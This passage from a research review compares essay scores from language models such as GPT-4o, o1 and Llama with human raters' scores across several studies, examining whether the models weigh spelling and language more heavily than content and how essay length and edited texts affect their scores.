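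Averaging scores over several runs is only useful if the runs agree to some extent. The researchers checked this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when a story gets nearly the same score on every run, and close to 0 when two runs on the same story differ as much as runs on different stories. It was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for GPT-4o, but 0.01 for Mixtral and −0.04 for Llama 3, whose scores were therefore almost pure noise. Mixtral's and Llama 3's overall scores still correlated with their criterion scores, most strongly with spelling for Mixtral (0.78) and with plot logic for Llama 3 (0.80). But if scores happen to be higher on one run, several can rise together whatever the story is like, so these correlations are very weak evidence of how either model weighs spelling against plot, and only the results from the three OpenAI models are useful here.

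### Agreement with the teachers on each criterion

The first two columns of figures in this table are rank correlations with the teachers' scores, where 1 means the model and the teachers ranked the 20 stories in the same order. The other three columns are average scores.

| Criterion | GPT-4o with teachers | o1 with teachers | Average, teachers | Average, GPT-4o | Average, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
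| Headline | 0.16 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.96 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 | 3.85 | 4.45 | 4.87 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.77 | 4.38 | 4.78 |
| Conclusion | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3.76 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 | 3.93 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Imagery | 0.68 | 0.74 | 3.99 | 4.22 | 4.78 |
| Direct speech | 0.52 | 0.81 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 4.42 |
| Expression | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.74 | 4.01 | 4.11 |
| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81 | 3.43 | 3.35 | 2.91 |
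| Overall | 0.58 | 0.74 | 3.65 | 4.34 | 4.41 |

Both models agreed with the teachers most on spelling and much less on the main part and plot logic. On two other content criteria, headlines and conclusions, o1 matched the teachers slightly better than it did on expression. Agreement on content was also higher than for GPT-3.5, which reached only 0.28 on the main part and 0.43 on plot logic but already 0.73 on spelling.

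Some of the disagreement about content may come from the teachers rather than the models. Teachers probably agree with one another more about spelling than about suspense, much as the Swiss trainees in the study by Trüb and colleagues matched the experts better on spelling than on coherence. A different handful of teachers also graded each story. If they happened to be strict, the story's average fell on every criterion, and no model could have predicted that from the text.

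On average, o1 was 1.35 points more generous than the teachers on the headline and 1.26 points more generous on plot logic, the two largest gaps. It was about half a point stricter on spelling, although with 20 stories that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). o1 typically scored plot more than two points above spelling, whereas the teachers put them half a point apart, so its scores could mislead a pupil about what to practise. But these differences in severity don't show how much weight plot carries.

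Seßler and colleagues also compared the score distributions with a Mann–Whitney test. They found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the teachers on any of the four language criteria, and they took this as a sign that the model judges language much as humans do. This is weak evidence, because the test ignores which story got which score. Llama 3 showed no significant difference from the teachers on any of the ten scores, even though its scores were almost entirely noise.

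### Which criteria the overall scores followed

To estimate weight, the researchers correlated each grader's criterion scores with the same grader's overall scores.

| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot logic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Main part | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Expression | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Direct speech | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
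| Imagery | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Conclusion | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Introduction | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Headline | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The teachers' overall scores followed plot logic and the main part most closely, and spelling least. GPT-4o's overall scores followed spelling and imagery more closely than the teachers' did, and the main part slightly less closely. Both sets of scores followed plot logic and expression closely, and GPT-4o's correlation for plot logic was a little higher than the teachers'.

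GPT-3.5's correlation for spelling is 0.94, but all its other correlations are nearly as high or higher, so the spelling figure on its own doesn't show a particular preference for correct spelling. A story that did well on one criterion did well on all of them. Seßler and colleagues suspect this is because the model writes its scores one after another and each score influences the next. GPT-4o shows a milder form of the same pattern. Its nine correlations average 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the teachers, so its high correlation for spelling may come partly from a general tendency of its scores to rise and fall together.

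That explanation doesn't work for o1. Its correlations average 0.75, slightly below the teachers', yet its overall scores followed spelling as closely as GPT-4o's did. o1 is therefore better evidence than GPT-4o that these models give spelling more weight than teachers do. Even so, the researchers had some reason to present o1 as the more human-like grader, since its overall scores followed the main part exactly as closely as the teachers' did.

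The Technical University of Munich (TUM), where most of the research team works, repeated this view in a summary for a wider audience, *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), which says o1 "behaved more like human raters". o1's scores did vary more across criteria than those of the older GPT models, and its overall scores were closer to the teachers' than GPT-4o's were. But the apparent weights it gave the criteria were no closer to the teachers'. Spelling had the second-highest correlation with o1's overall scores and plot logic the fifth-highest, while for the teachers plot logic came first and spelling last. Averaged over the nine criteria, o1's correlations differ from the teachers' by 0.13, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o, mainly because o1's overall scores correlated so weakly with its scores for direct speech. TUM also reports that GPT-4 tended to reward neat formatting, which none of the ten criteria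 covers.

GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with the teachers' overall scores at 0.58. The teachers' spelling scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.61, so the spelling scores alone predicted the overall scores about as well as GPT-4o did. This comparison slightly favors the spelling scores, because a strict teacher lowers both the spelling score and the overall score of the same story. o1's overall scores correlated with the teachers' at 0.74, higher than the spelling scores did.

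### How much 20 stories can show

Correlations based on 20 stories are imprecise. The teachers' 0.61 for spelling has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.83, and the 0.89 for GPT-4o and o1 has one of 0.74 to 0.96. Chance could just about produce a gap that large, and because it was the largest of the nine gaps between GPT-4o and the teachers, it probably overstates the true difference. For the main part, GPT-4o's interval is 0.61 to 0.93, which easily includes the teachers' 0.88. These correlations therefore provide almost no statistical support for the claim that GPT-4o gives the main part less weight than teachers do.

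Seßler and colleagues report simple correlations, which can't separate the effects of expression and spelling on the overall score, because pupils who express themselves well usually also spell well. o1's overall scores correlate at 0.95 with expression and at 0.89 with spelling. If its expression and spelling scores correlated with each other at 0.80, a regression on these two criteria would give coefficients of 0.66 for expression and 0.36 for spelling. If they correlated at 0.94, the coefficient for spelling would be about zero, and o1's overall scores would correlate with spelling only because they follow expression. A regression on all nine criteria wouldn't be reliable, because 20 stories are far too few to estimate nine coefficients. The correlation of 0.90 between the teachers' plot logic and overall scores is also inconclusive, since teachers may raise the plot score of a story they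 like overall.

All 20 texts were stories, and a teacher grading an argumentative essay might weigh spelling differently. Each model's scores all came from a single prompt that didn't specify what an overall judgement should include, and a detailed rubric could have produced different weights. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well weigh the criteria differently, but the study shows no clear trend to extrapolate. Agreement with the teachers on the main part and plot logic rose from each OpenAI model to the next, while the correlation between spelling and the overall score was the same for o1 as for GPT-4o.

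### Adding up the scores instead

The graders in this study gave their overall scores directly. If a school added up the criterion scores instead, the spread of scores on each criterion would affect that criterion's influence, as the formula for effective weight shows. GPT-4o and o1 bunched their scores for the main part much more tightly than the teachers did. The following calculation illustrates the effect with only two criteria, the main part and spelling, given equal stated weights.

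| | Teachers | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, main part | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation, spelling | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Main part's share, covariance set aside | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Main part's share, if the two correlate at 0.8 | 44% | 37% | 37% |

Without the covariance, the main part's share is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For the teachers this is 0.94² / (0.94² + 1.16²), or about 40%, so spelling would count for more than the main part because their spelling scores varied more. With the scores from GPT-4o or o1, the main part would count for only 28%. The two criteria almost certainly correlate positively, however, and a positive covariance moves both shares closer to half, as the last row shows for an assumed correlation of 0.8.

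For o1, the result depends heavily on which criteria are summed. If plot logic replaces the main part, and the covariance is again ignored, plot logic's share is 37% for the teachers, 30% for GPT-4o and 38% for o1. If all nine criteria are included, spelling accounts for 15% of the summed variances for the teachers, 22% for GPT-4o and 11% for o1. Spelling would therefore have more influence in GPT-4o's scores than in the teachers' in all three versions, but in o1's only in the first.

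### Two later studies of German school writing

Two later studies measured how closely models agreed with humans on separate criteria in German texts. They test whether models generally agree with humans more on language than on content. They can't confirm or refute the finding about how models weigh the two, because neither study had a model give a free overall score.

In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) built directly on the work of Seßler and colleagues. They used 101 typed scripts from the Austrian school-leaving exam, each with a longer and a shorter text and grades from one human examiner. Of the four open-weight models they tried, only Llama 3.3 70B was stable enough for the full set of experiments. Mixtral gave the middle grade to almost every text. With the official rubric but no examples, Llama 3.3's agreement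 with the examiner on the longer text (measured by quadratic weighted kappa) was about the same for content (0.39) and language norms (0.41), and much lower for structure (0.09) and style (0.19). On the shorter text, agreement was higher for language norms (0.23) than for content (0.07).

The researchers then tried ten other set-ups, most of which gave the model graded sample texts. In all eleven set-ups, agreement on the shorter text was higher for language norms than for content. On the longer text it was higher in six and lower in five. In one of the best set-ups, the model first graded sample texts and was shown the correct grades after each attempt, and its agreement on the longer text was 0.49 for content, 0.55 for structure and 0.50 for language norms. These figures are unstable, since two set-ups that used the same kind of examples for the longer text produced kappas of 0.36 and 0.50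 for language norms. The scripts were also scans, and the models treated some text-recognition errors as the students' mistakes, which may have lowered agreement on language in particular.

The other study, by Maurice Fürstenberg, who co-wrote the original study, found the opposite of the 2025 pattern. It appears in Müller and Fürstenberg's *DeutschGPT* (2025), a collection on AI in German lessons. A Year 9 class wrote argumentative texts on whether being an influencer is a dream job, got feedback from the commercial tool fiete.ai and revised their drafts. Fürstenberg, who sits on the scientific advisory board of the company behind the tool, scored the resulting 34 texts on seven criteria, each from 1 to 11, and compared his scores with the tool's. Overall agreement was poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.28. It was best on the quality of the arguments, the most complex criterion, and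 notably poor on spelling and the use of quotations. The spelling criterion covered only commas and capital letters, and there were too few texts for reliable results on any single criterion.

The written feedback suggests that even where the tool's scores for arguments were close to Fürstenberg's, the reasons often differed. In half of its comments on arguments, the tool recommended more objective or more persuasive language, while Fürstenberg's most frequent objection was that examples were missing or too vague. The tool's advice did fit the rubric, which listed suitable language among the requirements for a good argument. For the conclusions of the texts, the scores themselves sometimes differed. One student ended by writing that everyone must decide for themselves whether to become an influencer but should be aware of the possible consequences. The tool gave this conclusion 11 points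 out of 11, and Fürstenberg gave it 4 because it consisted of generalities.

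## Larger comparisons of model grades and human grades

The German comparison used only 20 stories, so its correlations were very imprecise. Other researchers have compared models with human raters on hundreds or thousands of essays, but hardly any could repeat the German test. Comparing weights directly requires a freely chosen overall score and separate criterion scores from both the humans and the model, and most large collections lack one or the other. The larger studies therefore provide mostly indirect evidence, such as which kinds of essays models and humans disagree on, or which text features correlate with their scores.

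### Thin essays and long essays with errors

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout on 1,783 argumentative essays and 1,569 stories by American pupils, both from ASAP (the predecessor of ASAP 2.0), and on 1,917 essays from DREsS. Each model received the task, the rubric and the essay, and returned a score with a short explanation.

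On both ASAP sets, the two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72. No model got above 0.30 with the human raters on these sets, and the best result on DREsS was 0.34, from Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the GPT models, stayed between 0.12 and 0.19. Some of the disagreement between models and humans was about how high to score rather than which essays were better. For example, Llama 3's scores on the argumentative essays had a correlation of 0.57 with the first human rater's, but a kappa of only 0.30.

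Mathew and colleagues then read essays on which the model and human scores differed widely. Many of those with low human scores were readable but short, and gave little justification for their claims. The models often scored these higher than the humans did, with comments that the essay addressed the task. Other essays were well developed and got top marks from the humans. The models scored these lower, and their comments mentioned small mistakes in spelling, punctuation or capitalisation. Mathew and colleagues concluded that models overrate thin essays and penalise minor errors too heavily in good ones.

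The conclusion about errors is weakly supported. It comes from cases the researchers inspected, and they say that no existing dataset can test whether human raters forgive small errors when the content is good. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the maximum human score, so whenever a model marked one of these essays down, for whatever reason, there was an error for it to mention.

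Choosing essays by their human score can also produce this pattern, even if the graders treat spelling the same way. Suppose a model's scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's and correlate with them at 0.57. If the human puts a group of essays two standard deviations above average, the model will put them, on average, 1.14 above. A second human rater, whose scores correlate with the first's at 0.72, would put them at 1.44 and would also seem to underrate them. The same effect makes any other grader seem generous towards the weakest essays. The models also avoided extreme scores, which widens the gap at both ends.

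### Essay length as a cue

There is better evidence for the claim about thin essays, because several studies have measured how closely scores follow length. The table combines figures from Kucia and colleagues, from Rangel and Davalos, and from an older study, Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*

| Essays | Model | Length with human scores | Length with model scores |
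|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, argumentative | GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| ASAP, argumentative | Llama 2 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ASAP, stories | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| ASAP, stories | Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| ASAP 2.0 | 18 open-weight models (median) | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On the American school essays, human scores followed length more closely than any model's did. Rangel and Davalos found that in the shortest fifth of their essays, up to 234 words, the median model graded 0.52 points higher than the humans on the six-point scale. In the longest fifth, from 478 words, it graded 0.78 points lower. All 18 open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the short essays higher than the humans did and the long ones lower.

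Word count alone predicted the human scores better than any of the open-weight models tested with only the rubric. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set the word counts at which the score should rise by a point. On the remaining essays, this rule reached a kappa of 0.688 with the human scores, while the best of those models reached 0.604.

This does not fit well with the view that models grade a text by its surface and humans by its content. Kucia and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 70B followed the rubric's content criteria more closely than human graders did on ASAP 2.0, and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. Rangel and Davalos also think that models that give length less weight may grade closer to the rubric.

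Kundu and Barbosa, by contrast, argue that better writers produce more good sentences in the time allowed, in which case length itself may have no effect on human scores. The short essays that Mathew and colleagues inspected fit this explanation, because they also lacked justification. If Kundu and Barbosa are right, the models respond weakly to length partly because they judge content poorly. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare well-developed essays with padded ones of the same length.

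When Rangel and Davalos controlled for essay length, the median correlation between model and human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36, so the models' scores reflected some quality that word count doesn't measure. But length still correlated with human scores at 0.64 after they controlled for the median model's score, which means the models' scores mostly didn't reflect whatever the human raters rewarded in longer essays.

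The pattern doesn't extend to learners' essays. On DREsS, Llama 3.1 70B's grades tracked essay length about as closely as the human grades did, and on ELLIPSE they tracked it more closely. Five of the six ELLIPSE criteria concern language, and human raters may give little credit for length on those.

Newer proprietary models may differ from the open-weight ones. Rangel and Davalos gave 50 essays to four Claude models. Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.734, almost level with Fable 5.1, while Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.613 and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.511. Because the human scores correlate so strongly with length, the two best models' scores probably correlate with it more strongly than the open-weight models' scores do, but the study reports no length correlations for them.

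### Language features and overall scores

Kundu and Barbosa also counted the misspellings in the ASAP essays. Human scores were slightly higher for essays with more misspellings (correlations between 0.10 and 0.16). GPT-3.5's scores were lower for such essays (−0.12 for the argumentative essays and −0.24 for the stories), while Llama 2's scores were barely related to misspellings (0.04 and −0.10). They took this as a sign that the models consider mistakes that human graders often overlook.

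These were total counts, not rates per hundred words. A 600-word essay with twelve misspellings has a lower rate than a 200-word essay with eight, but a higher count. Human raters gave long essays much better scores, and this alone could make misspellings seem to raise human grades. GPT-3.5's scores hardly varied with length, so length did little to raise their correlation with misspellings. Length therefore probably explains part of the difference between GPT-3.5 and the humans.

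*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* (2026), a conference abstract, compares how 16 text features related to scores from human raters and from Qwen, a Chinese family of models, on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The results are closer to those that Seßler and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. The human and Qwen scores were highly consistent overall, but Qwen's scores gave more weight to accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex syntax, especially in high-scoring essays. Complex vocabulary could also compensate for grammar and spelling errors in Qwen's scores. The human raters tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and visual presentation.

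Visual presentation is also a surface quality, and arguably has less to do with writing ability than spelling does, so the human raters weren't judging only ideas. The abstract supports the claim that a model can give language more weight than humans do while producing similar overall scores, but it doesn't give the size of the differences or the version of Qwen.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested more recent models on work by older students. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. University staff had already marked all of them for the students' degrees. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and compared the models' marks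 with the staff's on the other 608.

For each of these 608 assignments, they measured word count and 32 linguistic features, including vocabulary range, sentence complexity, cohesion and writing errors. The human marks correlated reliably with five of the 33 features, mainly measures of advanced vocabulary, readability and errors. The weighted average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20. The models' average correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

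Part of this gap may come from noise in the human marks. Each assignment had just one human mark, whereas the model marks were averaged across three models, which removes some of their individual errors, as Corsi and colleagues point out. In studies they cite, two human markers' marks for comparable work correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. At 0.47, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.15 between a feature and the human marks to about 0.10. With 608 assignments and 33 tests, a correlation must reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant, so a feature could influence both sets of marks equally but be significant only for the models.

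The study suggests that models' marks follow language more closely than human marks do at some universities, but it can't show that they follow content less closely, because none of the 33 features measures the quality of an argument. The models' marks were also much too close together. When staff marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models' marks were 11.9 too low for assignments in the top class and 11.6 too high for assignments below 50.

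Mathew and colleagues compared content and language more directly, using the models' explanations. For each of the ASAP stories, they counted how often an explanation praised or criticised the ideas, organisation, style and conventions, which include spelling. They then trained a statistical model to predict the overall score from these counts, and estimated how much each count changed the prediction on average. The table adds up these estimates for praise and criticism and converts them into rough shares.

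| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| Organisation | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Style | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| Conventions | 25% | 15% | 13% |

For GPT-4.1, comments on ideas predicted the overall score best by a wide margin. For GPT-5 mini, comments on ideas and style predicted it about equally well, and comments on conventions predicted it least. GPT-3.5 was the only model whose comments on ideas predicted the score less well than its comments on conventions. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that models in general put spelling before content. However, a model's comments may justify a score without having caused it, and there are no comparable figures for the human raters.

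### Harsh scores for grammar

Kucia and colleagues studied criterion scores on a much larger scale, using 6,482 essays from ELLIPSE and 8,487 from DREsS. They also used 24,728 holistically scored essays from ASAP 2.0. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored both conventions and grammar about one point out of five lower than the human raters did, but its average score for content was close to theirs.

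This severity would hardly change the weight of grammar and conventions if a school added up all six ELLIPSE criteria with equal stated weights. Without the covariances, the two criteria together account for 36% of the variance in the human scores, and would account for 37% with Llama's scores under the short prompt.

Severity also distorts comparisons of agreement. Under the short prompt, Llama's kappa was 0.57 for cohesion and only 0.20 for grammar, which seems to suggest that it judged cohesion far better. But part of that gap comes from its harshness on grammar. To separate harshness from ranking, one can rewrite the formula for kappa:

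κ = 2rσ_hσ_m / (σ_h² + σ_m² + b²)

where r is the correlation between the human and model scores, σ_h and σ_m are their standard deviations, and b is the average difference between them. For grammar, the standard deviations are 0.69 and 0.54 and the average difference is −1.04. A kappa of 0.203 then implies a correlation of about 0.50. The next table gives the same calculation for the other criteria. The correlations are approximate, because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection.

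| Criterion | Difference, short prompt | Kappa, short prompt | Implied correlation, short prompt | Difference, full rubric | Kappa, full rubric | Implied correlation, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (ELLIPSE) | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Syntax (ELLIPSE) | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary (ELLIPSE) | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.67 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
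| Phraseology (ELLIPSE) | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −1.07 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Conventions (ELLIPSE) | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 | −1.03 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Grammar (ELLIPSE) | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.95 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Content (DREsS) | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | +0.02 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Organisation (DREsS) | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Language (DREsS) | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
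| Overall score (ASAP 2.0) | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

By this measure, Llama's ranking of the ELLIPSE essays was only slightly better on cohesion than on grammar. On DREsS, its content grades were nearly unbiased, but its ranking matched the human ranking less closely on content than on language. A small average difference therefore doesn't mean that a model judges content well, because it can grade strong arguments too low and weak ones too high, and these errors cancel out in the average.

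The table also helps explain why the full rubric improved agreement on the single overall score but usually reduced it on separate criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many criteria impose competing demands on the model. But the implied correlations barely differ between the two prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric mainly changed how severely the model scored and how widely it spread its scores. The model became harsher on cohesion and less harsh on overall quality, while its ranking of the essays stayed about as close to the human ranking.

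Corsi and colleagues also found little benefit from a full rubric. They tried 27 prompts on each model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about typical marks and the scoring procedure. The full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. None of the three prompts they chose for the main comparison included the full rubric.

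It is unclear why Llama was so harsh on grammar. Kucia and colleagues point out that their prompts didn't mention the writers' age, education or first language, so the model may have held English learners to the standard of an educated native speaker. Human raters routinely adjust their expectations to the writer. Mathew and colleagues told their models the pupils' grade level, but this improved agreement only slightly and not for every model or set of essays. They looked at overall scores, though, so the information might still have raised grammar scores.

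### A national exam with fixed weights

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that models judge language better than content when they grade Estonian exam essays with a detailed rubric. Their paper, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, uses essays from the 2024 trial run of the national exams, 781 by students in Year 9 and 764 by students in Year 12. Two human assessors had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria, four for content and structure and five for vocabulary, syntax, punctuation, spelling and formatting.

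The researchers sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, so that one score couldn't influence the next. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Year 9 essays, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Year 12 essays. The errors were broadly similar in size across the criteria, and no model was consistently best. On Year 9 totals, which run from 0 to 27, GPT-4o was off by 2.66 points on average and o4-mini by 2.68.

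The models did worse on the Year 12 essays. GPT-4.1 gave these students 4.68 points too many on average, and a prompt that told it to be stricter only reduced the excess to 4.27. Adding up the lower human scores on every criterion, and separately the higher ones, gives a range of plausible totals. GPT-4.1's total fell within this range for 64% of the Year 9 essays but only 36% of the Year 12 ones. The researchers' claim of near-human accuracy fits the Year 9 essays much better.

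The models weren't especially good at grading spelling and punctuation either. Karjus and colleagues trained simple statistical models on error counts from correction software and other text features. For punctuation, spelling and formatting, the statistical models predicted the human scores better than the language models did, particularly in Year 12. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical models, which were trained on human scores and could predict decimals, while the language models had to give whole numbers. Even so, the result differs from that for the German stories, where GPT-4o and o1 matched the teachers best on spelling.

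Estonia's rules also fix the stated weights in advance. In the official Year 12 exam, content is worth 25 of the 60 points, spelling and grammar 20, style 10 and structure 5. A well-argued essay can therefore lose at most 20 points for spelling and grammar, whether a human or a model grades it. Karjus and colleagues don't report how widely the models' scores vary on each criterion, so the effective weights remain unknown.

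## Experiments that change the language and keep the content

In ordinary essays, spelling tends to vary with other qualities, so even thousands of essays can't fully separate its effect on grades from theirs. Several research teams have therefore edited only the language of a text and had models grade both versions. Any difference between the grades beyond the random variation between runs comes from the edit, though not necessarily from the language alone.

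### One essay in three versions

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with edits that change a text's language and keep its content. One example is a short text from ELLIPSE, scored 3 out of 5, by a school student learning English who wants to open a shop for expensive shoes and clothes. GPT-4 Turbo produced two new versions of it, one with the errors corrected and one with advanced vocabulary and complex sentences.

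| Original | Corrected | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| wanna save up and work hard to get money | want to save up and work hard to earn money | accumulate sufficient capital and diligently strive to generate income |
| open my own personal store | open my own personal store | inaugurate my own boutique |
| outer collectives | other collectibles | assorted collectibles |
| awlays had a passhine for shoes | always had a passion for shoes | an enduring zeal for exclusive footwear |
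| i think ill be veary succes full | I think I'll be very successful | I am confident that it will herald substantial success |

The corrected version keeps the student's plan and most of the wording. But GPT-4 had to guess what "outer collectives" meant, and the student may have meant outerwear, since the phrase follows "shoes" and "clothes". The complex version describes the same plan in the language of a business brochure and makes a stronger claim by changing "I think" to "I am confident".

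Wang and colleagues used software to check how much of the meaning survived. It turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with a maximum similarity of 1. Corrected versions of the ELLIPSE essays averaged 0.94 and complex versions 0.75. The complex versions clearly isolate the effect of language less well, though 0.75 doesn't mean a quarter of the content was lost, because the measure also reacts to wording.

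### Eight edits to 1,100 exam essays

For the larger part of the experiment, Wang and colleagues took 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam for non-native speakers of English, and made eight altered versions of each. They chose the edits after reading the rubrics of five English assessments, all of which emphasise accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation. Each LLM received the exam question, the essay and the TOEFL rubric, and gave a score from 1 to 5 in half points. The effect of an edit is the average change in score:

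ΔS = (1/N) Σ [S(edited essay) − S(original essay)]

N is the number of essays, and S is the score the model gives. The researchers also tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, smaller and older language models that they first had to train on 9,900 scored essays. The table shows BERT and three of the LLMs.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
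| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Add verb agreement errors to half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap 30% of words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
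| Shuffle all sentences | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

GPT-4's scores moved in the expected direction for every edit. They fell by 0.80 points for misspellings and 0.29 when all the sentences were put in random order. BERT's scores hardly changed when the sentences were shuffled, and those of the other two models of its type fell by at most 0.19 points. Yet these older models agreed with the human scores far better than GPT-4 did, with kappas of about 0.74 against 0.38. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs follow the rubric more broadly, even though their scores match human scores less well. The evidence that they follow the rubric more broadly is good, as far as it goes, because a grader that ignores the order of sentences can't be judging organisation, however well its scores agree with those of people who do. Such a grader can probably still match human scores because well-organised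 essays usually have good grammar too.

GPT-4's written feedback also reflected the changes in language more clearly than the changes in order. Three annotators tried to detect the edits by comparing its comments on original and edited ELLIPSE essays, without seeing the essays themselves. They succeeded for all of the more complex versions and 68% of the misspelled ones, but only 20% of the fully shuffled ones. This may be partly because GPT-4 often criticised the organisation of the originals too, so shuffling changed its comments less.

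GPT-4 Turbo wrote the complex and simple versions from the corrected text, so their scores also reflect the removal of errors. Subtracting the effect of correction leaves a complexity effect of 0.66 − 0.92 = −0.26 for GPT-4 and 1.19 − 0.64 = +0.55 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 therefore scored the ornate essays lower than the plain corrected ones, while Llama 3 scored them higher. By the same calculation, simplification lowered GPT-4's scores by 1.16 points and Llama 3's by 0.81. But the simple versions were also about one standard deviation shorter than the originals, and in the printed example both the complex and simple versions lost their paragraph breaks, so these figures don't measure the effect of vocabulary and syntax alone.

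### Why 0.80 and 0.29 can't be compared directly

In the table, GPT-4's penalty for the spelling edit is nearly three times its penalty for the organisation edit. That ratio depends on how much damage each edit did, so it doesn't by itself show how much weight GPT-4 gives to spelling and organisation. Misspelling 30% of the words in half the sentences adds roughly 15 errors per hundred words, on top of those the student had already made. If the penalty grew in proportion to the number of errors, between five and six extra misspellings per hundred words would lower the score as much as shuffling the whole essay, and three would lower it less than shuffling.

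Shuffling the sentences may also have done less damage than one might expect. In the shoe shop example, the first and last of the five sentences happened to stay in place, and the result reads almost as well as the original. The student had listed loosely related plans, so their order mattered little. The same edit would do more damage to a tightly argued essay.

The misspelling software also made changes that a reader would take for grammar mistakes or wrong words. In the same text, it turned "do this as a job" into "do these as a job" and "high branded" into "highest branded". The score for "spelling" therefore also reflects some errors in grammar and vocabulary.

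None of the eight edits was meant to damage content. Shuffling, for example, leaves every claim and reason in the essay. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose not to edit content because, they argued, one can change language without changing content, but not content without changing language. Their own examples suggest that the first claim is too optimistic. The second doesn't rule out an experiment on content, since one can at least measure the side effects on language. The study shows that GPT-4 was sensitive to language errors, but not whether it was more sensitive to them than to a bad argument.

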